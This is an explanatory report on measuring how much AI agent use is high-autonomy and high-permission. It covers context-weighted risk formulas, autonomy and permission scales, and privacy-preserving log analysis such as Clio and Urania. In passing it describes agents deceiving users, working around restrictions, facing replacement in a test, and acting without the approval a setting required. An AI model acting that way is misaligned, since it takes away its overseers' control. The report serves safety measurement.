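# Measuring how often AI systems work with high autonomy and broad permissions

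## Why context frequency matters and how a context is defined

An AI agent is a language model connected to tools that let it read files, run commands, send messages or change records. Some agents wait for a person to approve every step, while others have passwords and permission to make payments, and run overnight with nobody watching. AI companies, government institutes and academics have begun to study how common each arrangement is, drawing on usage logs, data that products record automatically, surveys and public records.

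Much of the interest in context frequency comes from safety testing. Researchers usually test models for misbehavior, such as deceiving a user or working around a restriction, by building a scenario, running the model through it many times and counting the runs that go wrong. This gives the rate of misbehavior in that scenario, but people deciding whether to release the model or how to regulate it would rather know the rate in actual use, which can differ by orders of magnitude.

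### From a test rate to a usage rate

Testers tend to pick scenarios where trouble is likely, because rare failures are otherwise hard to observe. For example, *SchemeArena* (Ruan, Nair and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of covert misbehavior by agents, kept a scenario only if at least one model had misbehaved in it, so its rates apply to scenarios already known to produce failures.

Test prompts also differ from ordinary ones. *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove* (2026) compares two public sets of harmful requests with a sample of 9,089 real chatbot queries. On a word-based similarity measure, the test prompts score 0.18 against one another and 0.057 against the real queries. The paper concludes that a clean benchmark result does not support any claim about deployment without a further assumption linking the two. It leaves open whether the test prompts resemble real attacks,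 because there is no large public collection of attacks to compare them with.

An alternative is to start from real use. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, took a uniform sample of conversations from OpenAI's ChatGPT, cut each one off after a user's message and had a newer model write the next reply. When the frequency of a misbehavior later changed by a factor of at least 1.5, this method predicted the direction of the change 92% of the time. Predictions based on prompts that OpenAI had collected because earlier models failed on them were right 54% of the time on the same categories, barely better than chance.

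But the main study left out business accounts, OpenAI's coding agent Codex, and the API, which customers use to build a model into their own software. One would expect to find powerful tools and little supervision there. A sample of 1 million conversations will also probably miss a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Williams and colleagues suggest that future versions oversample risky cases and then correct for the resulting bias. That correction depends on how common the risky cases are.

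### The weighting formula

A weighted average connects the two kinds of rate. A context is the set of conditions an AI system works under: its task, tools, permissions and supervision. The context share is the fraction of usage that falls in a given context, and the conditional rate is how often the model misbehaves there. Then

overall rate = Σ (context share × conditional rate)

where the sum runs over all contexts and each piece of usage belongs to exactly one of them. An invented example shows how the formula behaves.

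| Context | Context share | Conditional rate | Contribution to overall rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 94% | 0 | 0 |
| Supervised agents | 5% | 1 in 100,000 | 0.05 in 100,000 |
| High-autonomy, high-permission agents | 1% | 1 in 1,000 | 1 in 100,000 |
| All use | 100% | | 1.05 in 100,000 |

The rarest context accounts for 95% of the total. Quoting the test rate of 1 in 1,000 as the rate in use would overstate the problem by a factor of about 95, and ignoring the rarest context would understate it by a factor of 21.

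If the high-autonomy, high-permission share rises from 1% to 3% and chat falls to 92%, the overall rate nearly triples to 3.05 in 100,000, even though the model is the same. Doubling the share of supervised agents instead, with chat falling by the same amount, would raise the original rate by only about 5%. If the riskiest context is known only to make up between 0.1% and 3% of use, with chat absorbing the difference, the overall rate could be anywhere from 0.15 to 3.05 in 100,000, a twentyfold range.

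Roboticists face the same effect when routes, seasons or task assignments change while a robot's performance under each condition stays constant. *Towards Trustworthy Physical Intelligence* (2026) measures this drift as half the sum of the absolute changes in the shares. The paper's own illustration scores 0.20 on this index. The shift in the invented example above scores only 0.02, yet it nearly triples the rate because it goes into the one context that matters. An index that treats all shares alike is therefore poorly suited to detecting such shifts.

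Since the 1980s, software engineers have used "operational profiles", which describe how people really use a program. Musa (1996) writes in *The Operational Profile* that these were meant to make testing as realistic as possible, so that reliability measurements would be realistic too. In *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?*, Yu, Engelmann and colleagues (2026) reviewed 210 safety benchmarks and recommend a similar correction for chatbots. For each category of harmful request, they would multiply the fraction of requests that the model fails to refuse by the prevalence of such requests in real traffic.

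Dobbe, writing on system safety, argues that failures of AI systems emerge from interactions between people, organizations and software, so probabilities borrowed from component engineering may give false assurance. Yu and colleagues reply that nuclear power and aviation have the same difficulty, and that engineers in those fields use such estimates to compare orders of magnitude and find the main contributors to risk. This reply is persuasive as a reason to use the formula to find the dominant context, but it does not justify quoting an overall rate to two decimal places.

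### How finely to divide usage

A conditional rate measured in one part of a context applies to the rest only if the rate is roughly constant throughout the context. *CUBICS* (Herd, Kelly and Trapp, 2026) makes this assumption explicit in a method for machine-learning components such as vision systems. The method divides operating conditions into situations, for instance rain or no rain, low or high wind, and day or night, which makes eight combinations. It estimates a failure rate for each situation, with its own uncertainty, and weights the estimates by how often the situations seem to occur. A single pooled failure rate would hide, for example, that a camera system fails mostly in heavy rain, and would also hide which situations have very little data.

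Agents vary in many ways. Just ten kinds of task, five levels of autonomy and five levels of permission make 250 contexts, and most would be nearly empty in any practical sample, so some contexts have to be grouped. The group of most concern for safety is the high-autonomy, high-permission context, in which an agent acts without timely human review and can cause effects that are serious or hard to reverse.

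Grouping varied situations into one context can distort the estimate, though. Suppose a test gives an agent high autonomy and broad permissions, and also lets it discover that its operator plans to replace it tomorrow. Few real sessions in this context will include that discovery, so applying the test rate to the whole context would inflate the total, perhaps by more than any error in the context share.

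### Autonomy, permissions and unsupervised time

Autonomy is how far an agent decides and acts without human direction or review. Permissions are the tools, credentials and system access it can use, whether or not it uses them. Unsupervised time is how long it runs before a person looks at what it is doing. People often speak of the three as one thing, but each can be high while the other two are low:

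- A research assistant chooses its own sources and line of inquiry, has only read-only search, and reports back within a minute. Only its autonomy is high.
- An official triggers each step and the agent then updates a database record or dispatches a formal notice. Safin and Balta (2026), in *Autonomy and Agency in Agentic AI*, call this a "supertool". Its permissions are high, but a person directs every action.
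- An agent converts 50,000 files overnight, following a fixed list of steps inside one folder. It runs unwatched for hours and decides almost nothing.

Run time is the easiest of the three to record. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), a study by Claude developer Anthropic, uses turn length, the time an agent works after a user message before it stops, as a proxy for autonomy but calls it imperfect. A faster model finishes the same work sooner, and running several agents in parallel shortens the turn further, even when the level of supervision stays the same.

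Benchmark scores are also a poor guide to how many agents work without review, because they measure capability rather than permission. *Separating Capability from Permission* (Zheng, Dong and colleagues, 2026) rates what an agent can do on one scale and what the organization allows it to do on another. An organization may require a very capable agent to ask before every action and let a weak one run freely on a narrow task.

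Permissions need some grading, since access to a calendar is hardly comparable to access to a bank account. Safin and Balta distinguish five levels of reach, from lowest to highest: no tools, safe local tools, read-only access to outside sources, changes that are easy to undo (such as drafts), and changes that are hard to undo (such as payments and final filings). They treat reversibility as a property of the action, regardless of who authorized it. Zheng and colleagues add that reversibility also depends heavily on the setting. An engineer can roll back a change to source code, but nobody can roll back a command that an agent has already executed in an industrial chemical process.

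A piece of work belongs to the high-autonomy, high-permission context only if it meets both conditions. Separate figures for autonomy and for permissions therefore only set bounds on the share of work that meets both.

### A published scale of autonomy

In *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents*, Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define five levels of autonomy by the role left to the user. They regard autonomy as a design decision, and illustrate this with one agent that handles the same request for a research report at all five levels, using the same model and tools.

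At level 1, the user is an operator who plans the work and asks the agent for help. At level 2, the user and agent are collaborators who divide the tasks, and the user can take over the agent's part at any time. At level 3, the user is a consultant, and the agent plans and carries out the work but asks for preferences and direction along the way. At level 4, the user is an approver, and the agent contacts them only when it meets an obstacle, such as a missing password or an action that needs sign-off. At level 5, the user is an observer who can read activity logs and use an emergency off-switch.

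*Defining AI Agents* (2026) describes another scale, by Kasirzadeh and Gabriel, that adapts the levels of driving automation, and Zheng and colleagues have a five-step scale. The wording of a level affects which systems are counted at that level. At level 5 of Feng and colleagues' scale, the user is an observer who cannot redirect the agent, so a coding agent that its user could interrupt but never does would not qualify. Safin and Balta adapt the same scale but allow the observer to intervene, so the agent would qualify under their version.

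Level 4 is also awkward, because whether an approver reviews the dangerous actions depends on which actions trigger a request. If an agent asks before logging in to a website but can issue refunds freely, it issues refunds without review. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) draws a line better suited to counting. Its level A2 covers agents that take a consequential action only after human approval or equivalent outside confirmation, and A3 covers agents that take such actions on their own within set limits.

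### How agents ask for and hold permissions

An agent's permissions consist of the access it has and the rules about when it must ask. Access can be hard to determine from tool names alone. Stein (2026) points out in *How are AI agents used?* that ChatGPT can reach a user's Google Drive in three ways: through a dedicated Drive tool, a browser tool with the user's login, or a tool that runs code with an access token. Searching a list of tools for the word "Drive" would find only the first.

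As for the rules, Michael and Roesner (2026), in *How Agents Ask for Permission*, reviewed 21 proposed systems and tried out five commercial agents in May and June 2026. The main arrangements they describe are these:

- fixed choices, such as "always", "once" or "never" for a given tool
- structured rules about particular actions and conditions
- instructions in ordinary language, which software or another model turns into a policy
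- a request to the user each time an action comes up
- review by a second AI model in the user's place
- bypass mode, a setting in which the agent acts without asking for permission

Products mix these, and the label on a setting can mislead. Michael and Roesner found that the Claude chatbot, set to "Needs approval", sometimes treated a request as implied consent and created an email draft without asking. In Claude Cowork, a desktop agent, they found no way inside the app to revoke access to a folder permanently, because old sessions still had access when reopened. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a remote browser, offered no permission settings for that browser and opened Gmail freely. Products change quickly, so these details may already be out of date, but a log of settings still records what the user chose, which may differ from how much review took place.

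A request for approval does not guarantee that a person reviews the action. *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants in the human-in-the-loop group approved 96 of the 238 overreaching actions that permission prompts showed them, about 40%. The analysis was exploratory and covered only seven distinct actions, so the exact figure may not generalize. Still, a study that counts every approved action as supervised will overestimate effective supervision.

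In non-interactive use, a script, schedule or other program starts the agent, and no person takes part in the exchange. The agent cannot ask for approval during the run, so it must either have the permissions it needs in advance or stop when it reaches an action it has no permission for. Such a run does not automatically belong to the high-autonomy, high-permission context, because the agent may have narrow permissions or a person may check its output before anything takes effect.

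### The unit of counting

A context share depends on the unit used as its denominator, and changing the unit can reverse a comparison. Crash data for self-driving cars illustrate this. *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) discusses the crash reports that US regulators collect from manufacturers and operators. A company whose cars drive more miles has more chances to crash, so a raw count reflects both the safety of the system and the size of the fleet. Dividing by miles driven removes the effect of fleet size, although differences in roads and driving conditions remain.

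Agent activity has no obvious standard unit comparable to the mile for driving. The smallest common unit is the tool call, one request by a model to run a tool, such as executing a command or sending an email. A turn may contain many tool calls. A session is a connected series of turns on one piece of work. A deployment is one configured use of an AI system by a customer or organization, and it may produce many sessions.

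If one supervised deployment makes 10,000 tool calls a day and nine unsupervised deployments make 100 each, or 900 together, unsupervised use is 90% of deployments but about 8% of tool calls. Both figures are correct, but the formula needs the one measured in the same unit as the conditional rate. Multiplying a misbehavior rate per tool call by the 90% would overstate the unsupervised contribution about elevenfold.

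| Unit | Kind of test result it matches | Use that weighs most heavily |
|---|---|---|
| Tool call | Fraction of individual actions that break a rule | Deployments with many small steps |
| Turn | Fraction of responses to a user message that contain misbehavior, as in the study by Williams and colleagues | Conversations with frequent user messages |
| Session | Fraction of complete multi-step runs in which the agent misbehaves at least once | Users who start many separate pieces of work |
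| Deployment | Fraction of configured systems that fail an audit or ever have an incident | Small systems, which count as much as large ones |

Most scenario tests of agents run a whole task, so their results are best combined with data counted by session, but the available data often use another unit. Anthropic counted tool calls on its API because it could not reliably link separate requests into sessions. It notes that this over-represents deployments that make many calls in sequence, such as software work with repeated file edits.

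Converting a per-call failure rate into a per-session rate requires an assumption about how failures are related. If each tool call goes wrong with probability p, independently of the others, then a session of n calls contains at least one failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ. With p at 1 in 100,000 and 200 calls, that is about 1 in 500. Real failures probably cluster, since an agent working around a restriction may make a dozen bad calls in a row. The same number of bad calls then falls in fewer sessions, so the true session rate is lower than the formula gives. A rate from test runs of 30 calls also may not hold for sessions of 300, because longer sessions give the agent more chances to go wrong and may give a person more chances to notice.

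## How private usage logs are turned into aggregate counts

The most direct way to measure the share of use in each context is to take a random sample of a developer's logs and count the records from each context. But the logs contain medical questions, legal troubles and company secrets, so developers restrict who may read them. The logs are also far too large for people to read. Several developers now have language models read the records, and analysts see only totals for large groups. Whether a rare context appears in the results depends on how the models sort the records and how large a group must be to be reported.

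### How Clio works

The best-documented system of this kind is Anthropic's Clio. Tamkin, McCain and colleagues (2024), in *Clio*, describe how it processes a sample of conversations:

1. A small, cheap language model reads each conversation and answers questions about it, such as what task the user wanted done. Each attribute is called a facet. Ordinary code computes the simpler facets, such as the number of turns. The model has instructions to leave out names and other private details.
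2. A second model converts each task summary into a list of numbers, so that summaries with similar meanings lie close together. A standard algorithm called k-means then divides them into clusters, often thousands of them.
3. Clio discards any cluster with too few conversations or too few separate accounts. These minimums are its aggregation thresholds.
4. A larger model reads a sample of summaries from each remaining cluster and writes a title and a short description, again without private details.
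5. A further model check looks for private information in the descriptions and removes any cluster that fails.
6. A model groups the clusters under broader headings, so that an analyst can start from a few dozen categories and work down.

For example, a request to fix the script that emails a company's unpaid invoices might be summarized as "debug an automated billing script" and placed in a cluster about automation scripts, under a heading for software development. The analyst sees the cluster's title, size and breakdown by other facets, but never the original request.

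Facets are limited to what the record contains. A conversation may show that an agent prepared a contract but not whether a lawyer checked it the next day, so supervision is harder to measure from logs than subject matter.

The sampling method also affects the shares. In some analyses, Tamkin and colleagues sampled conversations directly, which gives each one equal weight. In others, they sampled the model's outputs and then kept one per conversation, which overrepresents long conversations. If agents produce longer records than chat does, the second method will give agents a larger share of the same traffic than the first would.

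Anthropic has a separate version of Clio for catching misuse. It omits the thresholds and the final privacy check, and a small number of authorized staff can trace its results to individual accounts. In October 2024, Anthropic released a model that could operate a computer, and staff then used Clio to look for unexpected problems in conversations where the model did so. A developer may therefore be able to count rare contexts internally, even if they never appear in a published table.

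### Validation in 2024

To test Clio's accuracy, Tamkin and colleagues had Claude write 19,476 conversations on 20 broad topics in 15 languages. Clio clustered them without being given the topics and then matched each cluster to one of the 20. It placed 94% of the conversations under the right topic, compared with 5% for random guessing. On a second set about harmful subjects, such as drug manufacturing, accuracy was 84%. The researchers attribute part of the drop to Claude's reluctance to engage with such material, which probably also made the test conversations worse.

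Staff also read 200 real conversations and judged 96% of the summaries accurate. Most of the errors came from long conversations on several topics, where the summary left out some of the topics. Agent sessions are often long and varied, so their error rate could be higher.

These results are encouraging for common topics. But the average topic made up 5% of the synthetic data, so the test is weak evidence of accuracy for a context that makes up 0.01% of use. The test also covered only subject matter. Anthropic's *Appendix to “Enabling independent research on how people use Claude”* (2026) warns against citing the accuracy figures for questions about how the model behaved or how the user felt, which nobody had validated. Whether a person was really supervising an agent is a similar matter of judgment.

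In the privacy audit, a model checked material from 5,000 conversations at three stages for information that could identify a person or a small group. It found such information in about 10% of the raw conversations, about 1.5% of the summaries, and none of the final cluster descriptions. The auditing model had been right on 98% of 1,237 test examples. Clio's layered safeguards carry no mathematical guarantee of privacy, and Annamalai, De Cristofaro and Kairouz (2026) showed in *CLIOPATRA* that a deliberate attacker could defeat them in a local copy of the system.

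### Later uses of Clio

Anthropic soon applied Clio to more than four million conversations to learn which economic tasks people use Claude for. It has since renamed the system Anthropic Insights and opened it to a few outside groups. Anthropic's *Enabling independent research on how people use Claude* (2026) describes a pilot in which groups at Stanford, Oxford and the AI evaluator METR each designed a study of about 250,000 conversations from April and May 2026. METR's sample came from the coding agent Claude Code, and the other two groups' samples came from the Claude chatbot.

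The Stanford group found that people delegated consequential work, meaning work that affects others or is hard to undo, in over half of conversations. In nearly three-quarters of conversations, people set the direction and Claude assisted. Because these figures are separate, conversations with consequential work but no person setting the direction could make up anywhere from zero to about a quarter of the total. Even that share would not measure high-autonomy, high-permission use, because much of the consequential work was legal or financial guidance, which a person still has to act on.

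The pilot also showed how easily a badly worded question can make a count unreliable. The outside groups could not read Claude conversations to check the answers, so they tested their questions on WildChat, a public collection of chatbot conversations. WildChat contains more casual and creative use than Claude's traffic, and some questions that worked well on it gave misleading categories on Claude conversations. Anthropic withdrew one of the Oxford group's questions because it suspected the wording had misled the model.

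Like the usage results published in 2024, the pilot left out business accounts and customers who use Claude through the API. Clio could in principle process such records, but no system of this kind can count records that a developer never kept or isn't allowed to access.

### Fixed questions and open-ended clusters

OpenAI's 2025 study *How People Use ChatGPT* covered about 1.1 million conversations from May 2024 to June 2025. According to a summary from Harvard, no member of the research team saw the content of any message. Software first removed personal information, and five classifiers then labeled the messages. Each classifier was a language model with a list of categories written in advance. Annamalai and colleagues report that the longest list had 333 labels.

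The researchers worked in a "data clean room", a restricted environment for sensitive data. United Nations University's *What over 2.5 billion daily messages reveal about how people use ChatGPT* explains that they could run only queries approved in advance, which returned results only for groups of 100 or more users. In a Microsoft study of Bing Copilot, *Adopt ≠ Adapt* (2026), researchers analyzed files of classifier outputs and simple measurements, and published only totals that covered more than 200 users.

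Clio can also handle questions with a fixed list of answers. It tallies those answers and clusters only free-text ones. The choice between the two formats matters a great deal for measuring context shares. With a fixed question such as "Did a person approve the agent's last action: yes, no or unclear?", every record gets an answer from the same list, so a developer can count each answer and compare the counts from month to month.

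A cluster's size is much less stable, since two runs on the same data produce different clusters. Two summaries of the same activity may end up in different clusters because they use different words, and a small cluster may combine several activities. Each conversation also goes into only one cluster, although Anthropic estimates that about 10% of conversations with the Claude chatbot cover more than one topic. Anthropic therefore recommends using fixed categories to measure how common something is and clusters to learn what each category contains.

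Clusters are better for finding contexts that nobody thought to ask about. In 2024, for instance, Clio revealed a network of automated accounts generating search-engine keywords. No single conversation broke the rules, so checking each one for violations would have missed the network.

Fixed questions can also inflate counts. If the question is "What went wrong in this conversation?" and "nothing" is not an available answer, the model will name a problem every time. Even a well-designed question can greatly overcount a rare context. Suppose 10 records in a million belong to a context, and a classifier finds all 10 but also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 of the others. It will flag about 1,010 records, roughly 100 times the true number, despite classifying 99.9% of records correctly. Reading a sample of the flagged records would expose the error, but these systems are meant to avoid such reading,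 so a developer would need consenting users or a small authorized team to do the check.

### Differential privacy

Removing names and setting minimum group sizes reduces the risk to users but does not put a limit on it. Differential privacy does. The idea is to add randomness to an analysis, so that its output would be almost as likely if any one record were missing. Liu, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *Urania*, give the standard definition. Take any two datasets x and x′ that differ by one record. A method M is (ε, δ)-differentially private if, for every set of possible outputs E,

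Pr[M(x) ∈ E] ≤ e^ε × Pr[M(x′) ∈ E] + δ

The number ε limits how much one record can change the probability of any result, and δ is a small allowance for exceptions. If δ is zero, one record can raise the probability of a result by at most about 11% when ε is 0.1. It can multiply that probability by up to 2.7 when ε is 1, and by up to about 22,000 when ε is 10, which is little protection in the worst case.

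A common method for a single count is to add random noise with a typical size of about 1/ε. At ε = 1, the noise has a standard deviation of about 1.4, so a true count of 10 would usually come out between 8 and 12. At ε = 0.1, the standard deviation is about 14, so the noise obscures a count of 10 but barely changes a count of 10,000.

So a developer can still count a rare context under differential privacy if it queries that context directly and allocates enough of the privacy budget to it. Each further release of data adds to the total ε. This is harder when one customer produces many records. Urania's guarantee protects a single conversation rather than everything a user has written, and Liu and colleagues leave user-level protection as an open problem. The simple method needs noise 1,000 times as large, with a standard deviation of about 1,400 at ε = 1, to hide the presence of a customer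 whose agents may have produced up to 1,000 records. A developer could limit how many records each customer contributes, but the counts would then understate usage by the heaviest users of agents.

Urania, which Liu and colleagues built at Google, is a differentially private counterpart to Clio. It groups conversations with a private version of k-means that releases only the cluster centers. It then adds noise to the cluster sizes and drops clusters below a threshold. For each remaining cluster, it uses noisy counts to choose common keywords from a list of about 200. A model writes each cluster's description from these keywords alone.

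Urania's privacy protection greatly reduced accuracy. Liu and colleagues ran it on a public set of chatbot conversations at several levels of protection and compared the results with those of a simplified, non-private version of Clio.

| Setting | ε for the clustering step | Fraction of topics recovered |
|---|---|---|
| No privacy noise | no limit | 0.907 |
| Very low privacy | 10 | 0.723 |
| Low privacy | 8 | 0.461 |
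| Medium privacy | 4 | 0.271 |
| High privacy | 2 | 0.078 |

Between the very low and high settings, the number of clusters fell from about 3,700 to 300. The first step, lowering ε from 10 to 8, removed only 11% of the summaries but 36% of the topic coverage. Liu and colleagues suspect that the private clustering systematically excludes certain kinds of conversation, but their tests could not show which. Uncommon kinds seem most likely to be excluded, since a cluster center needs many nearby records to stand out from the noise. Annamalai and colleagues also note that the losses from differential privacy often fall disproportionately on outliers and underrepresented groups.

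These losses are hard to notice in the output. When a language model compared summaries from the two systems, it chose Urania's between 62% and 70% of the time. Someone who saw only Urania's results would find clear descriptions of the common topics and no sign that other topics were missing.

Later projects combine differential privacy with fixed questions. In *How are viral trends different from educational and commercial uses* (2026), Google researchers applied Urania to requests for images from Gemini models. They also asked multiple-choice questions about each conversation and added privacy protection to the tallies. OpenAI (2026) has turned its ChatGPT study into a regular data release called Signals, which uses automated classifiers, aggregation thresholds and differential privacy. Signals draws on 100,000 messages a month, and OpenAI's *Data dictionary* warns that the finer breakdowns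 are less precise because they use small parts of that sample.

### Why rare contexts disappear

Suppose a context makes up 1 in 100,000 records. A random sample of a million records will contain about ten from this context, so any threshold above ten suppresses it. Anthropic sampled about a million tool calls to study agents on its API. The table shows the expected number of records for several shares and sample sizes.

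| Context share | Sample of 100,000 | Sample of 1 million | Sample of 20 million |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 200,000 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 100 | 1,000 | 20,000 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 10 | 100 | 2,000 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 1 | 10 | 200 |

A context this rare can still matter. If agents misbehave in a tenth of such records, those records add twice as much to the overall misbehavior rate as the supervised agents do in the earlier invented example.

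A larger sample is the obvious remedy, and it can be inexpensive if the conversations are short. Tamkin and colleagues estimated in 2024 that Clio could process 100,000 conversations for about $49. At that rate, 20 million would cost about $10,000. Their estimate assumed conversations of about 1,000 tokens (word fragments), and a long agent session can cost far more to read.

Thresholds usually set a minimum number of users or accounts as well as records, to protect small groups and individual companies. A larger sample therefore does not help a context meet the threshold if only a few customers work in it. For example, if five companies run fully automated agents that produce 50,000 of a million records, a minimum of 100 accounts hides a context that makes up 5% of use. This is especially likely with autonomous agents, because one customer can start thousands of runs without adding a user.

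Detailed breakdowns push more counts below the minimum. If 10,000 of the million records show high autonomy, dividing them among 50 kinds of task and five levels of permission leaves an average of 40 per cell, so most cells would fall below a minimum of 100. Anthropic applies its minimum to both clusters and the intersections between them, and it plans to raise its minimums substantially. In a privacy audit of the 2026 pilot, testers at Imperial College London could not identify any user, but they linked one cluster to a popular open-source project. The higher minimums will make such links harder to find but will also hide more of the rare contexts.

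Developers could reduce the uncertainty that suppression creates by publishing the total share of records they suppress. For example, if the visible entries in a table of high-autonomy, high-permission use by industry add up to 0.5% of all records, then, apart from sampling and classification errors, readers know only that the true share is at least 0.5%. If the developer adds that suppressed entries contain another 0.3%, readers also know that the true share is at most 0.8%.

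For a single fixed category, a known threshold can be enough to set a maximum for the category's share. If the only rule is a minimum of 100 records, a category whose count is missing from a sample of a million records has a share below 0.01%. A minimum number of accounts sets no such limit, as the example of the five companies shows.

The suppressed total is less informative for open-ended clusters because Clio's current version merges some clusters that are too small to release. A rare context may therefore be inside a published cluster whose title describes something else, and the suppressed total would not include those records. A developer can avoid this by asking a fixed question first and clustering only the records that match.

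Publishing the total can occasionally reveal what the threshold was meant to hide. Anthropic gives the example of 100 conversations in which 70% show low frustration and 29% show medium, so the remaining conversation must show high frustration. Anthropic does not consider this a privacy harm unless it exposes something about an identifiable person, small group or organization. A more cautious developer could publish the total only when it covers several suppressed entries, or add a little noise to it, since an error of ten records would hardly matter in a total of 3,000.

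Anthropic has already published similar figures for clusters that its staff altered or removed by hand before sharing the pilot's results. They did this mainly to avoid explaining how users had got around safeguards. These clusters held 2.96% of the conversations in METR's study, 3.85% in Oxford's and 4.28% in Stanford's. The figures exclude clusters dropped for being too small.

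## Estimates from a developer's API traffic

Most usage studies described so far left out businesses that build their own agents on a developer's API. But half of Anthropic's February 2026 study of agent autonomy analyzes about a million tool calls that such agents made.

### What the developer can see

An online shop might use an agent to handle complaints. The shop's software sends the developer a request containing the agent's instructions, the conversation so far and a list of tools. The model returns a tool call, such as a refund for a particular order. The shop's software can then issue the refund immediately, hold it until an employee approves it or, during a test, return a fake confirmation without issuing the refund. The software adds the result to the conversation and sends everything back in a new request, and the model returns its next step.

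Anthropic divides an agent into four layers: the model, the harness (the software that runs the model in a loop), the tools, and the environment where the agent works. A customer who builds an agent on the API usually runs everything except the model. When a shop's agent issues a refund, the model developer's records contain the call and the reported result, but they don't show whether any money moved. If the shop's harness sends every refund above $100 to a manager, the developer can know this only if the agent's instructions mention the rule or the manager's reply appears in the conversation.

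### What the study measured

Anthropic drew a random sample of 998,481 tool calls from its API traffic in late 2025 and early 2026. Claude read each call together with the agent's instructions and the conversation up to that point, and scored it from 1 to 10 for risk and for autonomy. A risk score of 1 means nothing bad would follow if the action went wrong, and 10 means it could cause substantial harm. A low autonomy score means the agent seems to be following explicit human instructions, and a high one means it is operating independently. Anthropic set no rigid criteria for each number and relied on Claude's general judgment, so the scores are better for comparing actions than for measuring how dangerous any one action is.

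Claude also answered more specific questions about each call, with these results:

| Claude's estimate | Share of tool calls |
|---|---|
| The agent has at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or required approval | 80% |
| A human is in the loop in some way | 73% |
| The action is irreversible | 0.8% |
| A human is involved, on the simplest tasks | 87% |
| A human is involved, on highly complex tasks | 67% |

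Subtracting the reported shares from 100% leaves 27% of calls with no visible human involvement and 20% with no visible safeguard. At least 7% of calls therefore came from agents with a visible safeguard but no visible human involvement, such as an agent that runs alone with read-only access.

The simplest tasks included editing a line of code, and the complex ones included writing a compiler or searching for unknown security flaws. Anthropic offers two explanations for why humans are less involved in complex tasks. Approving each step becomes impractical when there are hundreds, and complex tasks may come mostly from experienced users, who tend to give agents more freedom. The second explanation is based on data from Anthropic's own coding agent, because the company could not measure how experienced API users were. Either way, a safety test that uses a long, difficult task probably resembles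 the less supervised part of the traffic.

Software engineering accounted for almost half of the calls. The software company Cosmic's summary of the study lists back-office automation at 9.1%, marketing and copywriting at 4.4%, sales at 4.3%, finance and accounting at 4.0%, and data analysis at 3.5%. The Decoder's headline, *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, overstates this concentration, because about half of the calls came from other kinds of work, including some 40,000 related to finance.

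The study covers one developer over a few months, and agents have changed quickly since then. Anthropic's later pilot with outside researchers left out API customers, so it cannot update these figures.

### Irreversible actions and the permission to take them

The 0.8% is a share of actions, so it doesn't measure the share of use in which an agent could do something irreversible. An agent's permissions also include access it has not used. Suppose every session has 125 tool calls, 124 that look up information and one that emails a customer. Then 0.8% of calls are irreversible, but the agent in every session has permission to send irreversible messages. If a safety test measures misbehavior per session among agents with such access, the matching context share is 100%.

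Irreversible actions are also not necessarily serious. Anthropic gives the example of an email to a customer, which cannot be unsent but usually does little harm. A faulty change to a hospital's booking system might be reversible within an hour but do much more damage in the meantime.

About 8,000 of the sampled calls seemed irreversible. The published totals do not show how many of those also lacked a human in the loop, so the number could be anywhere from zero to 8,000. If irreversible calls were as likely as any others to lack a human, about 2,200 calls, or 0.2% of the sample, would meet both conditions. Customers may well supervise irreversible actions more closely than others, which would lower the number, but fully automated systems for sending messages would raise it. The study does not show which effect is larger.

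### High risk and high autonomy together

Anthropic grouped similar actions into clusters with Clio and plotted each cluster by its average risk and average autonomy. Most clusters had low risk, while autonomy varied much more. The region where both are high was sparse but not empty. These are some of the examples that Anthropic published from the extremes of either scale:

| Cluster | Average risk | Average autonomy |
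|---|---|---|
| Hiding code that steals API keys inside ordinary software features | 6.0 | 8.0 |
| Moving sodium metal and reactive chemicals in a laboratory | 4.8 | 2.9 |
| Retrieving patients' medical records | 4.4 | 3.2 |
| Installing bug fixes in live web applications | 3.6 | 4.8 |
| Simulated attacks that steal credentials and gain extra privileges | 3.3 | 8.3 |
| Trading cryptocurrency for profit | 2.2 | 7.7 |
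| Sending meeting reminders | 1.7 | 7.6 |
| Routine checks that a system is running | 1.1 | 8.0 |

Only the key-stealing cluster scores above 5 on both scales, and Anthropic believes that many such cases are evaluations. The chemical and medical clusters carry more risk than most, but in both a person seems to direct the agent closely. The cryptocurrency cluster's risk score of 2.2 seems low for an agent that trades on its own, but Anthropic cannot tell whether anyone executed the trades.

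A cluster's average can also hide dangerous calls. If 950 calls in a cluster score 1 for risk and 50 score 9, the average is only 1.4. The average does set a ceiling on how many such calls there can be. On a scale that starts at 1, a call with a score of t or more contributes at least t − 1 points above the minimum. So if the cluster's average is m,

share of calls scoring t or more ≤ (m − 1) / (t − 1)

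The cluster of bug fixes has an average risk score of 3.6, so up to 37% of its calls could score 8 or more. The maximum is 17% for cryptocurrency trading and about 1% for routine system checks. The true shares are probably much lower, but the averages alone cannot rule out these maximums.

Two separate averages also don't show whether the risky calls in a cluster are the autonomous ones. For example, the cluster of bug fixes might consist of moderately risky work under moderate supervision. It would appear at the same point on the plot if it combined harmless fixes that a programmer requested one by one with risky fixes that an agent installed overnight.

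Clio's aggregation thresholds also removed small clusters from the plot, which matters most in the high-risk, high-autonomy region. A table counting individual calls by risk and autonomy score would avoid much of this problem. Anthropic has both scores for every sampled call. A cell such as "risk 7 or higher, autonomy 7 or higher" would combine customers from many industries, so it would be more likely than a narrow cluster to meet the thresholds.

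### Linking calls into sessions

Anthropic cannot link API requests into sessions, even though each request normally repeats the conversation so far. Many agents shorten a long history to save space. Some also hand parts of a job to other agents that start with a blank history, or send certain steps to another company's model. Any of these practices can prevent Anthropic from matching a request to the ones before it.

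Nobody can convert the study's figures into the unit that most agent tests use without session data. The error could be large. The following example is invented except for the shares in the last column of the first two rows, which are the study's figures for simple and highly complex tasks. It assumes that a person is involved in all of a session's calls or none.

| Kind of session | Sessions | Calls per session | Total calls | No human involved |
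|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple | 900 | 10 | 9,000 | 13% |
| Complex | 100 | 210 | 21,000 | 33% |
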